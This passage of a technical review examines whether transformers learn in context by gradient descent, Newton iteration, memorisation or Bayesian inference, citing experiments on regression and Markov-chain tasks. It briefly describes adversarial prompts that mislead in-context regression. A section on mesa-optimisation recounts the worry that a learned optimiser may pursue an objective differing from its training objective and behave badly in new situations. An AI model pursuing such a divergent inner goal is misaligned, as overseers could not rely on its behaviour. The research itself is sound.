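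Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer with $k + 8$ layers can carry out $k$ Newton iterations. Each demonstration's token holds its input $x_i$ and the product $M_k x_i$. Two attention heads subtract $\tfrac{1}{2} M_k S M_k x_i$ from this product and the MLP doubles the result, which gives $M_{k+1} x_i$. Three layers at the start set up $M_0$, and five at the end form the weights and the prediction. Because the tokens hold only vectors and never the matrix $M_k$, their width grows in proportion to $d$, not to $d^2$ as in the closed-form program of Akyürek and colleagues. Results from trained models are consistent with this. In 20 dimensions, a one-head model with a token width of 32 could imitate least squares, although the inverse matrix has 400 entries.

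However, the construction uses ReLU attention without a causal mask and one layer per iteration. It would need 29 layers to run 21 iterations, so the trained 12-layer model cannot be running it as written.

Fu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory, on the same tasks. The LSTM's predictions did not improve from layer to layer and were much worse than the transformer's. Its errors were most similar to those of gradient descent on one demonstration at a time (similarity 0.954, against 0.806 for the transformer), and it fitted recent demonstrations better than early ones. Its average error was close to that of five Newton iterations, even though Newton's method treats early and recent demonstrations alike, so a similar average error does not show that two methods work the same way.

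### A gradient method with Newton's speed

*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) is the main reply to Fu and colleagues. Vladymyrov and von Oswald, who both worked on it, also co-wrote the original gradient descent paper. It proves that GD++ is itself a second-order method. With suitable settings, the number of layers GD++ needs to come within a relative error $\varepsilon$ of least squares grows like $\log \kappa + \log\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the same rate as Newton iteration.

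In their proof, all layers but the last only transform the inputs, and the last takes a single gradient step. Each transformation changes a curvature $s$ to $s(1 - \gamma s)^2$, as before, with $\gamma$ set to one third of the inverse of the largest current curvature. In the worked example, the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature then falls from 6.9 to 3.4, 1.8, 1.22, 1.027 and 1.0005. Each early layer roughly halves the ratio, which accounts for the term $\log \kappa$. Once the ratio is close to 1, each layer roughly squares its distance from 1, which accounts for $\log\log(1/\varepsilon)$. All directions are then almost equally steep, so the last layer's gradient step gives almost exactly the least-squares answer.

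These layers compute an inverse. They turn each input $x_i$ into $M x_i$, where $MSM$ is nearly a multiple of the identity, so $M^2$ is nearly a multiple of $S^{-1}$. The last step predicts a multiple of $x^\top M^2 X^\top y$, which is therefore nearly a multiple of the least-squares prediction. Apart from a change of scale, the map $s(1 - \gamma s)^2$ with this choice of $\gamma$ is the standard Newton iteration for the inverse square root of a matrix.

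Trained networks also reach such speeds. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear transformers with one head per layer on noise-free tasks with 10 dimensions and 20 demonstrations. Always predicting zero gives an error of 10 on these tasks.

| Layers | Error of a trained linear transformer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.00016 |
| 5 | 0.0000002 |
| 7 | about $10^{-12}$ |

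Networks restricted to the form of GD++ did about as well. Plain gradient descent could not nearly match them, because at a condition number of 34, even the best schedule of seven step sizes guarantees only that the error in every direction falls below about 18% of its starting value.

The dispute over GD++ and Newton iteration is almost entirely about names. Both methods estimate an inverse from the prompt's own inputs and converge at the same rate, and Fu and colleagues cite the theorem in a later version of their paper as support for their own claim. One group stresses that the updates to the labels have the form of gradient steps, and the other stresses the inverse that makes those steps so effective. However, GD++ overwrites the inputs as it goes, while the construction by Fu and colleagues keeps the originals beside the transformed ones. Telling whether a trained GPT-2-style model does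 one or the other therefore requires examining its activations, because comparing predictions won't settle it.

The evidence on convergence speed contradicts the original hypothesis that each layer performs one step of plain gradient descent. It also contradicts the version in which each step uses a fixed preconditioner. Calling what these networks do "gradient descent" means applying the term to a procedure that may evaluate the gradient only once, after most of the computation is done.

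Vladymyrov and colleagues also prove that in any linear transformer of the kind they study, whatever its weights, the label entry of each demonstration after any layer equals $a\,y_i - u^\top x_i$, with the same number $a$ and vector $u$ for all demonstrations. The query's entry is $-u^\top x$. The architecture therefore guarantees an implicit linear model, so finding one in a trained linear transformer is weak evidence about what training has produced.

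Training does determine how $a$ and $u$ change from layer to layer, and this can depart from GD++ too. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear transformers on prompts with different noise levels, which call for different ridge penalties. With noise levels between 0 and 5, seven layers of GD++ had an excess error of 0.344, close to the 0.365 of ridge regression with a single penalty. Unrestricted linear transformers reached 0.047, about the same as ridge regression with a carefully tuned estimate of each prompt's noise (0.049). They shrank their predictions according to how much of the labels remained unexplained, and their updates resembled momentum, in which each step carries over part of the earlier ones. On these tasks, the trained networks therefore used neither GD++ nor single-penalty ridge regression, although they could represent both.

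### Labels beyond the training range

Gradient descent from zero, GD++, Newton iteration, ridge regression and least squares all make predictions that are proportional to the labels and, for a fixed set of examples, linear in the query. Prompts unlike the training data can therefore test all five methods at once.

Changing the labels is a cleaner test than changing the inputs. A Newton iteration with $\alpha$ fixed at $1/s_{\max}^2$ for the training data diverges once the inputs are about 19% larger, and GD++ with learned values of $\gamma$ has a similar weakness. A transformer that fails on larger inputs may therefore still be running one of these methods, with constants that no longer fit. Larger labels would not make either method fail.

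In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) trained more than 30 transformers on linear functions of one variable, $f(x) = ax + b$. For training, they drew $a$, $b$ and the inputs from a standard Gaussian. They then tested the models on larger values of $a$ and $b$. The labels have no noise, so least squares recovers the function exactly from two demonstrations.

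| Standard deviation of $a$ and $b$ in the test | Error, 12 layers | Error, 18 layers | Error of always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 52.2 |
| 10 | 73.5 | 64.6 | 199.3 |

If a method's predictions were proportional to the labels, raising the label scale from 3 to 10 would multiply its squared error by about 11. The 12-layer model's squared error grew by a factor of about 245.

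Plots of the predictions show why. Each model's predictions stayed within limits that Naim and colleagues call boundary values. When they trained models with $a$, $b$ and $x$ between −5 and 5, the largest possible label was 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. Given demonstrations of $f(x) = 9x$, the predictions of their largest such model followed the line until they reached about 30 or −30, then went flat. Far beyond these limits the predictions became erratic. Training on a wider range widened the limits but made the models less accurate on small values.

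Naim and colleagues conclude that their models do not perform linear regression. They propose that the models adapt pairs of inputs and outputs stored from training, but acknowledge that they have not shown this. They also tested one simpler alternative, averaging the labels of the three nearest demonstrations. Its errors differed greatly from the models' errors, as they were larger on familiar functions and much smaller on extreme ones.

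The flat stretches rule out every method on the list as an exact description of these models, because each method predicts a straight line. A network could still approximate one of those methods within the range it saw in training and saturate outside it. Akyürek and colleagues' own construction multiplies numbers using a curve that works only for small values, and training does not push a network to keep its arithmetic accurate for values that never occur. Naim and colleagues' argument therefore holds only if a model that uses linear regression within the training range would also use it outside that range.

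Some independent evidence supports poor arithmetic as the explanation. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues found that the transformers' mean squared error levelled off at about $10^{-5}$, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent, and that the models had trouble learning even to multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry. Linear attention multiplies by design, which may be why the seven-layer linear networks reached $10^{-12}$. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, the error that exploded on larger targets came from problems with a condition number of 5. Gradient descent solves such problems quickly, so their difficulty cannot explain that failure.

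*Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) also uses synthetic regression tasks to challenge the inference that a transformer matching the performance of least squares or gradient descent must be implementing one of them. The title is right if learning least squares means computing the least-squares answer on any prompt, but too strong if it means that transformers use nothing like a least-squares solver on familiar prompts. The layer-by-layer convergence that Fu and colleagues measured would then be hard to explain.

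### What adversarial prompts add

The attacks by Anwar and colleagues provide a similar test, and it applies to more methods than the two they used for comparison, one gradient step and least squares. Many steps of gradient descent, GD++ and Newton iteration also predict a weighted sum of the labels. An attacker can therefore force a chosen prediction by changing a single label enough, as with one linear attention layer, unless that label's weight is zero. Forcing a chosen prediction from eight-layer GPT-2-style models generally took changes to several labels, although changing one *input* was enough.

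But the required label is extreme. For least squares with 40 demonstrations in 20 dimensions, a single label typically has a weight of about 0.16 in the prediction, so forcing an unrelated prediction takes a label roughly nine times the usual size. A model whose outputs saturate, like the models of Naim and colleagues, would resist such a label even if it solved ordinary prompts by Newton iteration. Like the flat stretches, the resistance therefore rules out an exact linear method on all prompts.

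Anwar and colleagues altered the inputs of a few demonstrations to mislead least squares. Some transformers made similar predictions to least squares on these prompts, but others did not. When the attacks were designed against the transformers instead, the two sets of predictions diverged much more, which shows that the transformers have weaknesses that least squares lacks. The gap in predictions widened as the attacker's target moved away from the true answer. Anwar and colleagues note that these results do not reveal the mechanism, because two models might run different algorithms or the same algorithm with different internal settings.

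Nobody seems to have tested the closed-form solver this way. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* draws its test queries from the training distribution and leaves other queries to future work. A solver that uses LayerNorm to divide might fail in a distinctive way on extreme prompts, which would give researchers a more specific signature to look for.

Anwar and colleagues also trained models on attacked prompts. Models trained with attacks on three demonstrations could withstand attacks on seven, and training against altered inputs reduced their accuracy on ordinary prompts only slightly. Least squares and gradient descent cannot discount a corrupted demonstration, so these models must have learned a different method, even though they had the same architecture and regression tasks as models trained on clean prompts.

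## Experiments that vary the training data

The number of tasks in the training data, like the presence of attacked prompts, can change which method a transformer learns. In most regression experiments, every training prompt has a new weight vector, so a model gains nothing by remembering old ones. If the prompts instead reuse a fixed list of weight vectors, a model can learn the list and use the demonstrations only to work out which one applies. This strategy fits the training data better than ridge regression does and has little in common with gradient descent on the demonstrations.

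### Remembering tasks or solving them

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression with 8-dimensional inputs, up to 16 demonstrations and label noise of variance 0.25. Before training, they drew $M$ weight vectors from a standard Gaussian. Every training prompt used one of these vectors, with new inputs and new noise. They then tested the models on the $M$ training tasks and on newly drawn tasks.

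For each kind of test there is a best possible predictor. On the training tasks, it is a weighted average of the stored weight vectors,

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^M p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(-E_i / 2\sigma^2)}{\sum_l \exp(-E_l / 2\sigma^2)} ,$$

where $E_i$ is the squared error of task $i$, summed over the demonstrations. Later work calls this the memorising predictor. On new tasks, the best predictor is ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance, which ignores the list.

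Suppose the list contains only the weight vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1), the noise variance is 1, and the prompt is the worked example, with label 1 for (1, 0), label 3 for (1, 1) and the query (1, −1). The summed squared errors of the two stored tasks are 2 and 5, so their weights in the average are about 0.82 and 0.18. The memorising predictor returns 1.45, while ridge regression returns 0 and least squares −1. If each demonstration occurs ten times, ridge regression moves to −0.69, but the memorising predictor moves to 2.00 because (2, 0) now has almost all the weight in the average. When the true task is not on the list, more demonstrations therefore concentrate the average on a wrong task.

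### How many tasks it takes

Raventós and colleagues trained their main model, an 8-layer transformer with the GPT-2 architecture, on 128 million prompts. With up to about 64 tasks, its error closely followed that of the memorising predictor, so it did well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew further, its predictions approached those of ridge regression much sooner than the memorising predictor's did. It then did far better than the memorising predictor on new tasks, although its loss on the training tasks was higher than the memorising predictor's, which is the lowest achievable.

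Unfinished training might explain this, since a model may need many prompts per task to memorise a long list of tasks. To test this, Raventós and colleagues kept the number of tasks fixed and increased the number of prompts, either by enlarging the batches or by training for twice as many steps. Below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the extra prompts brought the model closer to the memorising predictor on the training tasks. Above it, they brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though each task appeared more often.

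The threshold marks where the effect of further training changes, not where a model first does well on new tasks. So the model that Garg and colleagues trained on 10,000 weight vectors could be accurate on new tasks without having passed such a threshold.

Another possible explanation is that the model memorises the tasks imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each stored weight vector with a small Gaussian cloud, using the width that gave the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this imprecise memory. On tasks halfway between two training tasks, the transformer did as well as ridge regression after training on $2^{15}$ tasks, but not after training on $2^5$ or $2^{10}$.

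The threshold was roughly $2^{14}$ tasks for 8-dimensional inputs, $2^{15}$ for 16 dimensions and $2^{16}$ for 32. This slow growth is hard to reconcile with memorisation, because the number of stored tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with dimension. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also made the models less accurate. A smaller model had a lower threshold, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, and its threshold rose when Raventós and colleagues gave it more layers or wider token vectors.

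In one variation, the training tasks came from a Laplace distribution instead of a Gaussian, so ridge regression was no longer the best predictor. With enough tasks, the transformers matched the new best predictor. This favours the view that training fits the model to the distribution of its tasks over the view that the architecture always produces the same regression method.

### Four strategies for Markov chains

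Regression prompts label their inputs, whereas text is a single sequence in which each token is predicted and then helps predict later ones. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, varied the number of tasks in a setting closer to text. Each task was a Markov chain, a random process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. They drew between 4 and 2,048 chains with 10 states each and trained a two-layer transformer to predict every next state in sequences of 512 states.

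They describe the trained models with four strategies that combine two choices. A model can use either how often each state has occurred (unigram statistics) or which state has followed which (bigram statistics). It can then either weight the training chains by how well they fit these statistics (retrieval) or predict from the statistics alone (inference). Retrieval with bigram statistics is the Markov-chain version of the memorising predictor.

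Bigram inference estimates the probability that state $j$ follows the current state as

$$\frac{c_j + 1}{n + k} ,$$

where $n$ counts the earlier departures from the current state, $c_j$ counts how many of them went to $j$, and $k$ is the number of states. If the current state has occurred 20 times and state $j$ followed it 12 times, the estimate is 13/30, or about 0.43. The formula looks unlike regression, but it is a form of ridge regression. If the input is a vector with a 1 for the current state, the label is such a vector for the next state, and a penalty of $k$ pulls every weight towards $1/k$ instead of zero, the ridge solution is exactly this estimate. One gradient step that starts from weights of $1/k$ also reaches it, provided that the step size for each state is $1/(n+k)$. Simple counting can therefore pass for gradient descent here, as a similarity-weighted average can in regression.

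Park and colleagues used two tests to tell the strategies apart. They shuffled sequences, which destroys the bigram statistics but keeps the unigram ones, so only the predictions of models that use bigrams should change. To detect retrieval, they gave the model a sequence from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random chains.

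Models trained on few chains ended up retrieving, and models trained on many ended up inferring. At intermediate numbers, the models moved from retrieval to inference and then slowly back to retrieval. With 128 chains, the error on both familiar and new chains fell sharply after about 600 training steps. The error on new chains then gradually rose again as the model returned to retrieval.

Retrieval was more likely in larger models and on simpler tasks. Making the token vectors four times wider raised the number of chains needed for bigram inference sixteenfold, to 1,024. With only two states per chain, bigram inference almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains.

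Park and colleagues described models in transition by fitting each one's predictions with a weighted average of the four strategies, and the fit was almost perfect. They chose the weights using only familiar chains, yet the same weights predicted how the error on new chains rose and fell during training. This is a demanding test because the strategies differ much more on new chains than on familiar ones. But a weighted average of outputs doesn't show much about how the network produces them. As preliminary evidence about the internals, the researchers could reconstruct the training chains' transition probabilities from MLP neurons when the model was retrieving, but not when it was using bigram inference.

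### Fit against complexity

Memorising predictors have the lowest training loss, so it needs explaining why models often learn a general method first. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the training data and how complex it is. A general method needs only a short description, while the description of a memorising predictor must include every training task. They treat a partly trained model as a mixture of the two predictors. The log-odds in favour of memorising after $T$ training steps are

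$$\eta = \gamma\, T^{1-\alpha} \,(L_{\text{gen}} - L_{\text{mem}}) - \log 2 \,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big) ,$$

where $L$ is the average loss of each predictor on the training data and $K$ its complexity. The complexity is the size of the predictor's code and data after compression. The memorising predictor receives the weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ in the mixture, and the general one receives the rest. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the formula to the trained models.

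Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours the general method. The loss term grows with $T$ and eventually outweighs it, so the model shifts towards memorising. A longer list of tasks delays the shift because it makes the memorising predictor more complex and narrows its advantage in loss. When $\eta$ is zero, the time of the shift grows as the ratio of the complexity gap to the loss gap, raised to the power $1/(1-\alpha)$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling that ratio would make the general method last four times as long.

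Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on three kinds of task: noisy linear regression, classification, and drawing balls from urns with unknown contents. They fitted the three constants separately for each of 72 combinations of context length, task dimension and MLP width, using 11 training runs per combination. In linear regression, the formula explained on average 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions. Leaving out any of the constants made the fit worse. The fitted $\beta$ was smaller for models with wider MLPs, which means a smaller penalty on complexity. This agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that larger models are more likely to retrieve.

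The formula covers only how the two predictors are mixed, since the predictors themselves are already part of the model. Its weakest component is the measure of complexity, because the length of a compressed program may not reflect how hard the computation is for a transformer. The measure failed in three of the classification settings, and Wurgaft and colleagues restored the fit by multiplying the code size of the general method by five. Their quantitative tests also used only sequences from the training tasks.

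They also dispute the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, training only brings a model closer to ridge regression. In their own regression models with 256 and 512 tasks, the distance to ridge regression shrank throughout 100,000 training steps, but the distance to the memorising predictor shrank faster. They expect such models to memorise eventually, possibly after very long training. This is an extrapolation, and 512 tasks is well below either threshold that Raventós and colleagues measured, although the models differ. Raventós and colleagues cannot rule out a reversal after the 2 million steps for which they trained their smaller models. The formula is also consistent with Raventós and colleagues' result, since the shift to memorising never happens if the two predictors become equally good on the training data.

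Whichever account of very long training is right, a model that has come close to ridge regression may later move away from it, even if its architecture and data stay the same. A claim about which algorithm a small transformer uses therefore applies to a particular stage of training and number of tasks.

### Bayesian inference and gradient descent

The memorising predictor and ridge regression are both Bayesian, since each returns a posterior mean, but they use different priors. The memorising predictor's prior is the list of training tasks, and ridge regression's is a Gaussian over all possible tasks. Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above their threshold "non-Bayesian", meaning that it is not optimal when the prior is that list. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the useful question is under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, and they allow a preference for simple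 strategies as one of those assumptions. Much of this disagreement is about what belongs in the prior.

The Bayesian account of in-context learning predates the gradient descent hypothesis. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed that a model learns during pretraining that documents come from a mixture of hidden sources, or concepts. Given a prompt, the model in effect infers which concept $\theta$ could have produced it and averages over the candidates:

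$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_\theta p(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}) .$$

On this account, the model uses demonstrations to identify a concept it already knows, as may happen in the French example in the first section. The memorising predictor does the same kind of computation, and Raventós and colleagues take their results with few training tasks as support for the account. Their results with many training tasks fit it only if the model can form a prior broader than the tasks it has seen.

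Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, start from an identity for squared error. Let $f(x)$ be the true value at the query, $m$ the model's prediction and $b$ the posterior mean of $f(x)$ given the demonstrations. Since $f(x) - b$ averages to zero under the posterior, the cross term in the square vanishes and

$$\mathbb{E}\,[(f(x) - m)^2] = (m - b)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f(x)) .$$

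The variance is the uncertainty that remains after the demonstrations, and no model can remove it. The rest of the error, which they call the Bayes gap, depends on the model. Suppose a prompt has 10 noiseless demonstrations in 20 dimensions, with standard Gaussian inputs and weights. The demonstrations determine the weights in only half of the directions, so 50% of the initial error is unavoidable. By the earlier formula, the best single gradient step leaves 21/31, or about 68%, of that initial error, so its Bayes gap is about 18% of the initial error.

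Wakayama and Suzuki prove that a trained model's Bayes gap shrinks with more and longer training prompts, if the model has enough features and training finds the lowest loss on those prompts. When the prompts mix several types of task, the uncertainty about the type falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations. When the test inputs come from a different distribution, the bound on the Bayes gap grows in proportion to the distance between the two distributions, and the unavoidable error depends only on the test distribution.

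The title is broader than the theorem, which covers a special architecture called uniform attention. In this architecture, an MLP turns each demonstration into features, the attention layer averages them with equal weights, and a second MLP combines the average with the query. Attention therefore never compares the query with a demonstration, while the gradient descent construction depends on that comparison. A model with uniform attention can still approach the Bayesian prediction, so the Bayesian description does little to constrain the procedure the model uses.

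The Bayesian and gradient descent accounts agree when tasks have Gaussian weights and Gaussian noise, because gradient descent on the ridge objective then converges to the posterior mean. The gradient descent account is more specific only for networks with too few layers to converge, where it predicts the particular error that would remain after a small number of steps.

The Bayesian and gradient descent accounts differ when the prior is a short list of tasks. Gradient descent from zero weights fits a linear model to the demonstrations without using the stored tasks. Doubling both labels in the worked example would double its prediction, but would raise the memorising predictor's only from 1.45 to 2.00. A model that has memorised its tasks can thus be Bayesian without doing anything like gradient descent on the demonstrations.

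Both accounts can fail far from the training data. Naim and colleagues trained a model on functions $ax + b$ with $a$ and $b$ between −5 and 5, and it followed $9x$ up to about 30 and then flattened. At $x = 3$, where $9x$ is 27, a Bayesian predictor with that prior could predict at most 20. The model's predictions were therefore too high for the prior, and they were also too flat for linear regression. Behavioural tests on natural prompts are needed to determine whether language models satisfy the consistency conditions that Bayesian inference imposes.

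### Learning to predict every next element

Most of the regression models were trained on prompts built for in-context learning, unlike pretrained language models. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) asked whether gradient descent also arises when a model is trained to predict the next element of a sequence. They trained transformers on sequences from simulated dynamical systems, minimising the squared error of every prediction. In the simplest systems, each observation $s_{t+1}$ depends linearly on the previous one, $s_t$, through a matrix that the model has to infer from the sequence.

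Their account has two stages. The early layers bind consecutive observations together, so that the token for time $t$ also contains $s_{t-1}$. The later layers then treat every pair $(s_{t-1}, s_t)$ as a demonstration and fit a linear model $\Phi$ that maps each observation to the next. The loss for this fit at time $t$ is

$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \|s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\|^2 .$$

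They prove that one linear attention layer can take a gradient step on $L_t$, given tokens that hold $s_t$, $s_{t-1}$ and an initial prediction $\Phi_0 s_t$. The layer works as in the regression construction, except that the causal mask makes it take a different gradient step at each position, using only the pairs seen so far.

A single step size cannot suit all of these positions. In the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, for example, the correct $\Phi$ is −1. Each pair adds the same amount to the gradient, so one step from zero gives $\Phi = -\eta(t-1)$. With $\eta = 0.25$, this is the correct −1 at $t = 5$, but −0.5 at $t = 3$ and −2 at $t = 9$. Stacking such layers is an imperfect solution, because under a causal mask the stack carries out a biased procedure that von Oswald and colleagues expect to be slower than ordinary gradient descent.

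Their second construction therefore uses almost all of its layers to multiply each input $s_t$ by an approximate inverse of the matrix $\sum s_{t'} s_{t'}^\top$, which is summed over the earlier observations and includes a small regularising term. One gradient step at the end then gives nearly the regularised least-squares prediction. The proof by Vladymyrov and colleagues that GD++ is a second-order method divides the computation in the same way, so the gradient descent account had already departed somewhat from one plain step per layer.

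The evidence for the first stage is good. In a trained seven-layer softmax transformer with MLPs and LayerNorm, linear probes on the first layer's output at position 50 recovered observation 49 almost perfectly and earlier observations much less well. When each observation showed only part of the system's state, so that prediction needed a longer history, the probes recovered observations 46 to 49, which suggests that training produced as much binding as the task required. For systems with nonlinear dynamics, probes also recovered the system's hidden features from the early MLP layers, as expected if a later linear fit used them.

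Binding isn't specific to gradient descent, however, because a closed-form solver and bigram counting also need each input together with the observation that followed it. For the second stage, von Oswald and colleagues report a gradient-based mechanism that spans several layers and makes near-optimal use of the data, and they find that the same mechanism lets the models learn new tasks from demonstrations alone. Every method that converges to least squares makes near-optimal use of the data. Learning new tasks from demonstrations is the more important result for language models, since nobody trained these transformers on prompts made of labelled examples.

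They also designed the mesa-layer, a single attention layer that computes the regularised least-squares solution. It updates the matrix inverse at each position with the Sherman–Morrison formula, as the closed-form program of Akyürek and colleagues does. They reason that if ordinary transformers approximate least squares over many layers, adding a mesa-layer should improve them. An improvement would be weak evidence for that approximation, because a least-squares layer should help on least-squares problems whatever the ordinary layers do. Models made only of mesa-layers generally did worse than models that combined them with softmax attention. This fits the two-stage account, because softmax attention is better suited to copying and binding.

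### Is it a mesa-optimiser?

Von Oswald and colleagues take the term "mesa-optimisation" from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), where Hubinger and colleagues introduced it. In that paper, an optimiser is a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A mesa-optimiser is an optimiser produced by another optimiser, such as the training procedure. Hubinger and colleagues worried that a mesa-optimiser's objective might differ from the training objective and lead it to behave badly in new situations.

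Von Oswald and colleagues use the term to stress that the model acquires its learning procedure through training. The term fits in that respect, and their account also names a specific inner objective, $L_t$, which differs from the loss that training minimises over all sequences. The term fits less well with regard to search and representation. Successive gradient steps on $\Phi$ are a search in a modest sense, but a network that prepares an inverse and then takes one step hardly searches. In the one-step construction, the activations also hold only the errors from which one could calculate $L_t$, not its value. The memorising predictor arguably comes closer to the definition because it scores each candidate task by its squared error, though it then averages the candidates instead of choosing one.

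The safety concern applies only weakly here. The inner objective is to predict the sequence so far, which directly serves the training objective, and $\Phi$ is a small linear model that lasts for one prompt. Failures on unfamiliar inputs, such as the growing errors on large labels, need not come from a conflict between the two objectives, because poor arithmetic outside the training range would have the same effect. The term reasonably describes where the procedure comes from, but it suggests more about goals than these experiments support.

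### Inputs that depend on one another

Successive observations of a dynamical system are correlated, but most regression experiments draw each input independently. In *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) added such correlations to linear regression prompts. They analysed a simplified linear attention model in high dimensions and compared the results with trained linear and softmax attention. Their models predict only the label of the final query, so the work concerns the form of the data, not the next-element objective.

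If the demonstrations' inputs are correlated with one another but not with the query, a prompt of length $\ell$ behaves like a prompt of independent examples with length

$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1 + \rho}{k_2 + \rho}\; \ell ,$$

where $\rho$ is the variance of the label noise and $k_2$ is the average, over positions, of the summed squared correlations between one input and all the inputs, itself included. Independent inputs give $k_2 = 1$ and no loss. Suppose that neighbouring inputs have a correlation of about 0.61, which decays exponentially with distance. Then $k_2$ is about 2.1, and with noise of variance 0.25 a prompt of 40 demonstrations is worth about 21 independent ones. The formula holds for weak correlations and can break down when they extend over much of the prompt.

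If the query is also correlated with the demonstrations, as the latest observation in a sequence always is, the error falls because nearby demonstrations carry extra information about the query. This helped linear attention modestly and softmax attention much more. Letey and colleagues suggest that softmax can concentrate on the most informative tokens, while linear attention compresses the prompt into fixed summary statistics. The linear theory behind the exact gradient descent constructions does not account for softmax's advantage.

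## Comparisons of in-context learning with fine-tuning inside pretrained language models

The fine-tuning claim is about language models, so experiments on small networks trained on synthetic sequences cannot settle it. Dai and colleagues tested it on GPT models trained only to predict text. They put demonstrations in the prompt, separately fine-tuned the same model on those demonstrations, and compared how the two procedures changed its predictions and activations. Their algebraic argument holds for any model weights, so the case for the claim depends on these measurements.

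### The duality and its missing loss

The argument starts from an older result about a single linear layer trained by gradient descent. By the chain rule, the gradient of any loss with respect to the layer's weights is the gradient with respect to its output, $g_i$, multiplied by the transposed input, $x_i^\top$. Let $e_i = -\gamma g_i$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate. A layer that starts from $W_0$ and trains on inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ then computes

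$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i^\top\Big) x = W_0 x + \sum_i e_i \,(x_i^\top x) .$$

The last sum is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys, the error signals $e_i$ as values and the new input as the query. A trained linear layer therefore equals the untrained layer plus linear attention over its training data.

Dai and colleagues use this identity in reverse to interpret linear attention as a starting matrix plus an update. The starting matrix is $W_{\text{ZSL}} = W_V X (W_K X)^\top$, where $X$ holds the query's own tokens, so $W_{\text{ZSL}}\, q$ is the head's output with no demonstrations (the zero-shot setting). The update, or demonstration term, is the sum of $v_i k_i^\top$ over the demonstration tokens, and they treat the values $v_i$ "by analogy" as error signals.

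But they do not derive a loss that measures fit to the demonstrations and whose gradient is this sum. The forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* raises this objection by asking what function the meta-gradient is the gradient of.

The demonstration term can always be written as a gradient step on some loss. The loss $-\sum_i v_i^\top W k_i$ has the gradient $-\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$, so one step of size 1 adds exactly this term. But this loss is linear in $W$, so it has no minimum, and its gradient is the same however well the weights already fit the demonstrations. In the worked example, with inputs as keys and labels as values, the added weights are (4, 3). If the starting weights are zero, adding them is a gradient step on the squared loss. If the starting weights are (1, 2), which fit both demonstrations exactly, the gradient of the squared loss is zero,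 but attention still adds (4, 3). The new weights (5, 5) predict 5 and 10 for demonstrations whose labels are 1 and 3.

Another difficulty is that $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ contains the query's tokens, so it changes with every query and is not a set of parameters that fine-tuning could update. The actual parameters are $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_Q$, and no change to them can reproduce the demonstration term for all queries. For a query of a single token $x$, the head without demonstrations returns $W_V x\,(W_K x)^\top W_Q x$, which grows eightfold when $x$ doubles, whatever the matrices are, while the demonstration term only doubles. Dherin and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Chen and colleagues that a prompt cannot be converted exactly into the existing weights of linear attention. Chen and colleagues had to add bias terms to the attention layers to make the conversion exact.

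The identity also covers only one layer. From the second layer on, the query's tokens already carry information from the demonstrations, so even the supposed initial weights differ from those of the zero-shot model.

### Measurements in two GPT models

Dai and colleagues used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six datasets. The datasets cover sentence sentiment or subjectivity (SST2, SST5, MR and Subj), news topics (AGNews) and inference between sentences (CB). The prompts contained up to 32 demonstrations.

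To make fine-tuning resemble in-context learning, Dai and colleagues updated only the key and value matrices and took one gradient step per example, in the order of the prompt. They also used the same text template and the ordinary next-token loss. They then list four properties that the two procedures share: both perform gradient descent, use the same examples, process them in the same order and act through attention keys and values. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* points out that the first property restates the thesis and the experimental design guarantees the other three. The restrictions are sensible, but the shared properties are therefore not evidence that in-context learning works by gradient descent.

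For each dataset, Dai and colleagues used validation accuracy to choose the best of seven random seeds for the demonstrations and the best of 36 learning rates for fine-tuning. The chosen rates ranged from 0.00016 to 0.2. The lowest came from an extra search on SST5, which they ran because none of the original 36 rates improved on the smaller model's zero-shot performance.

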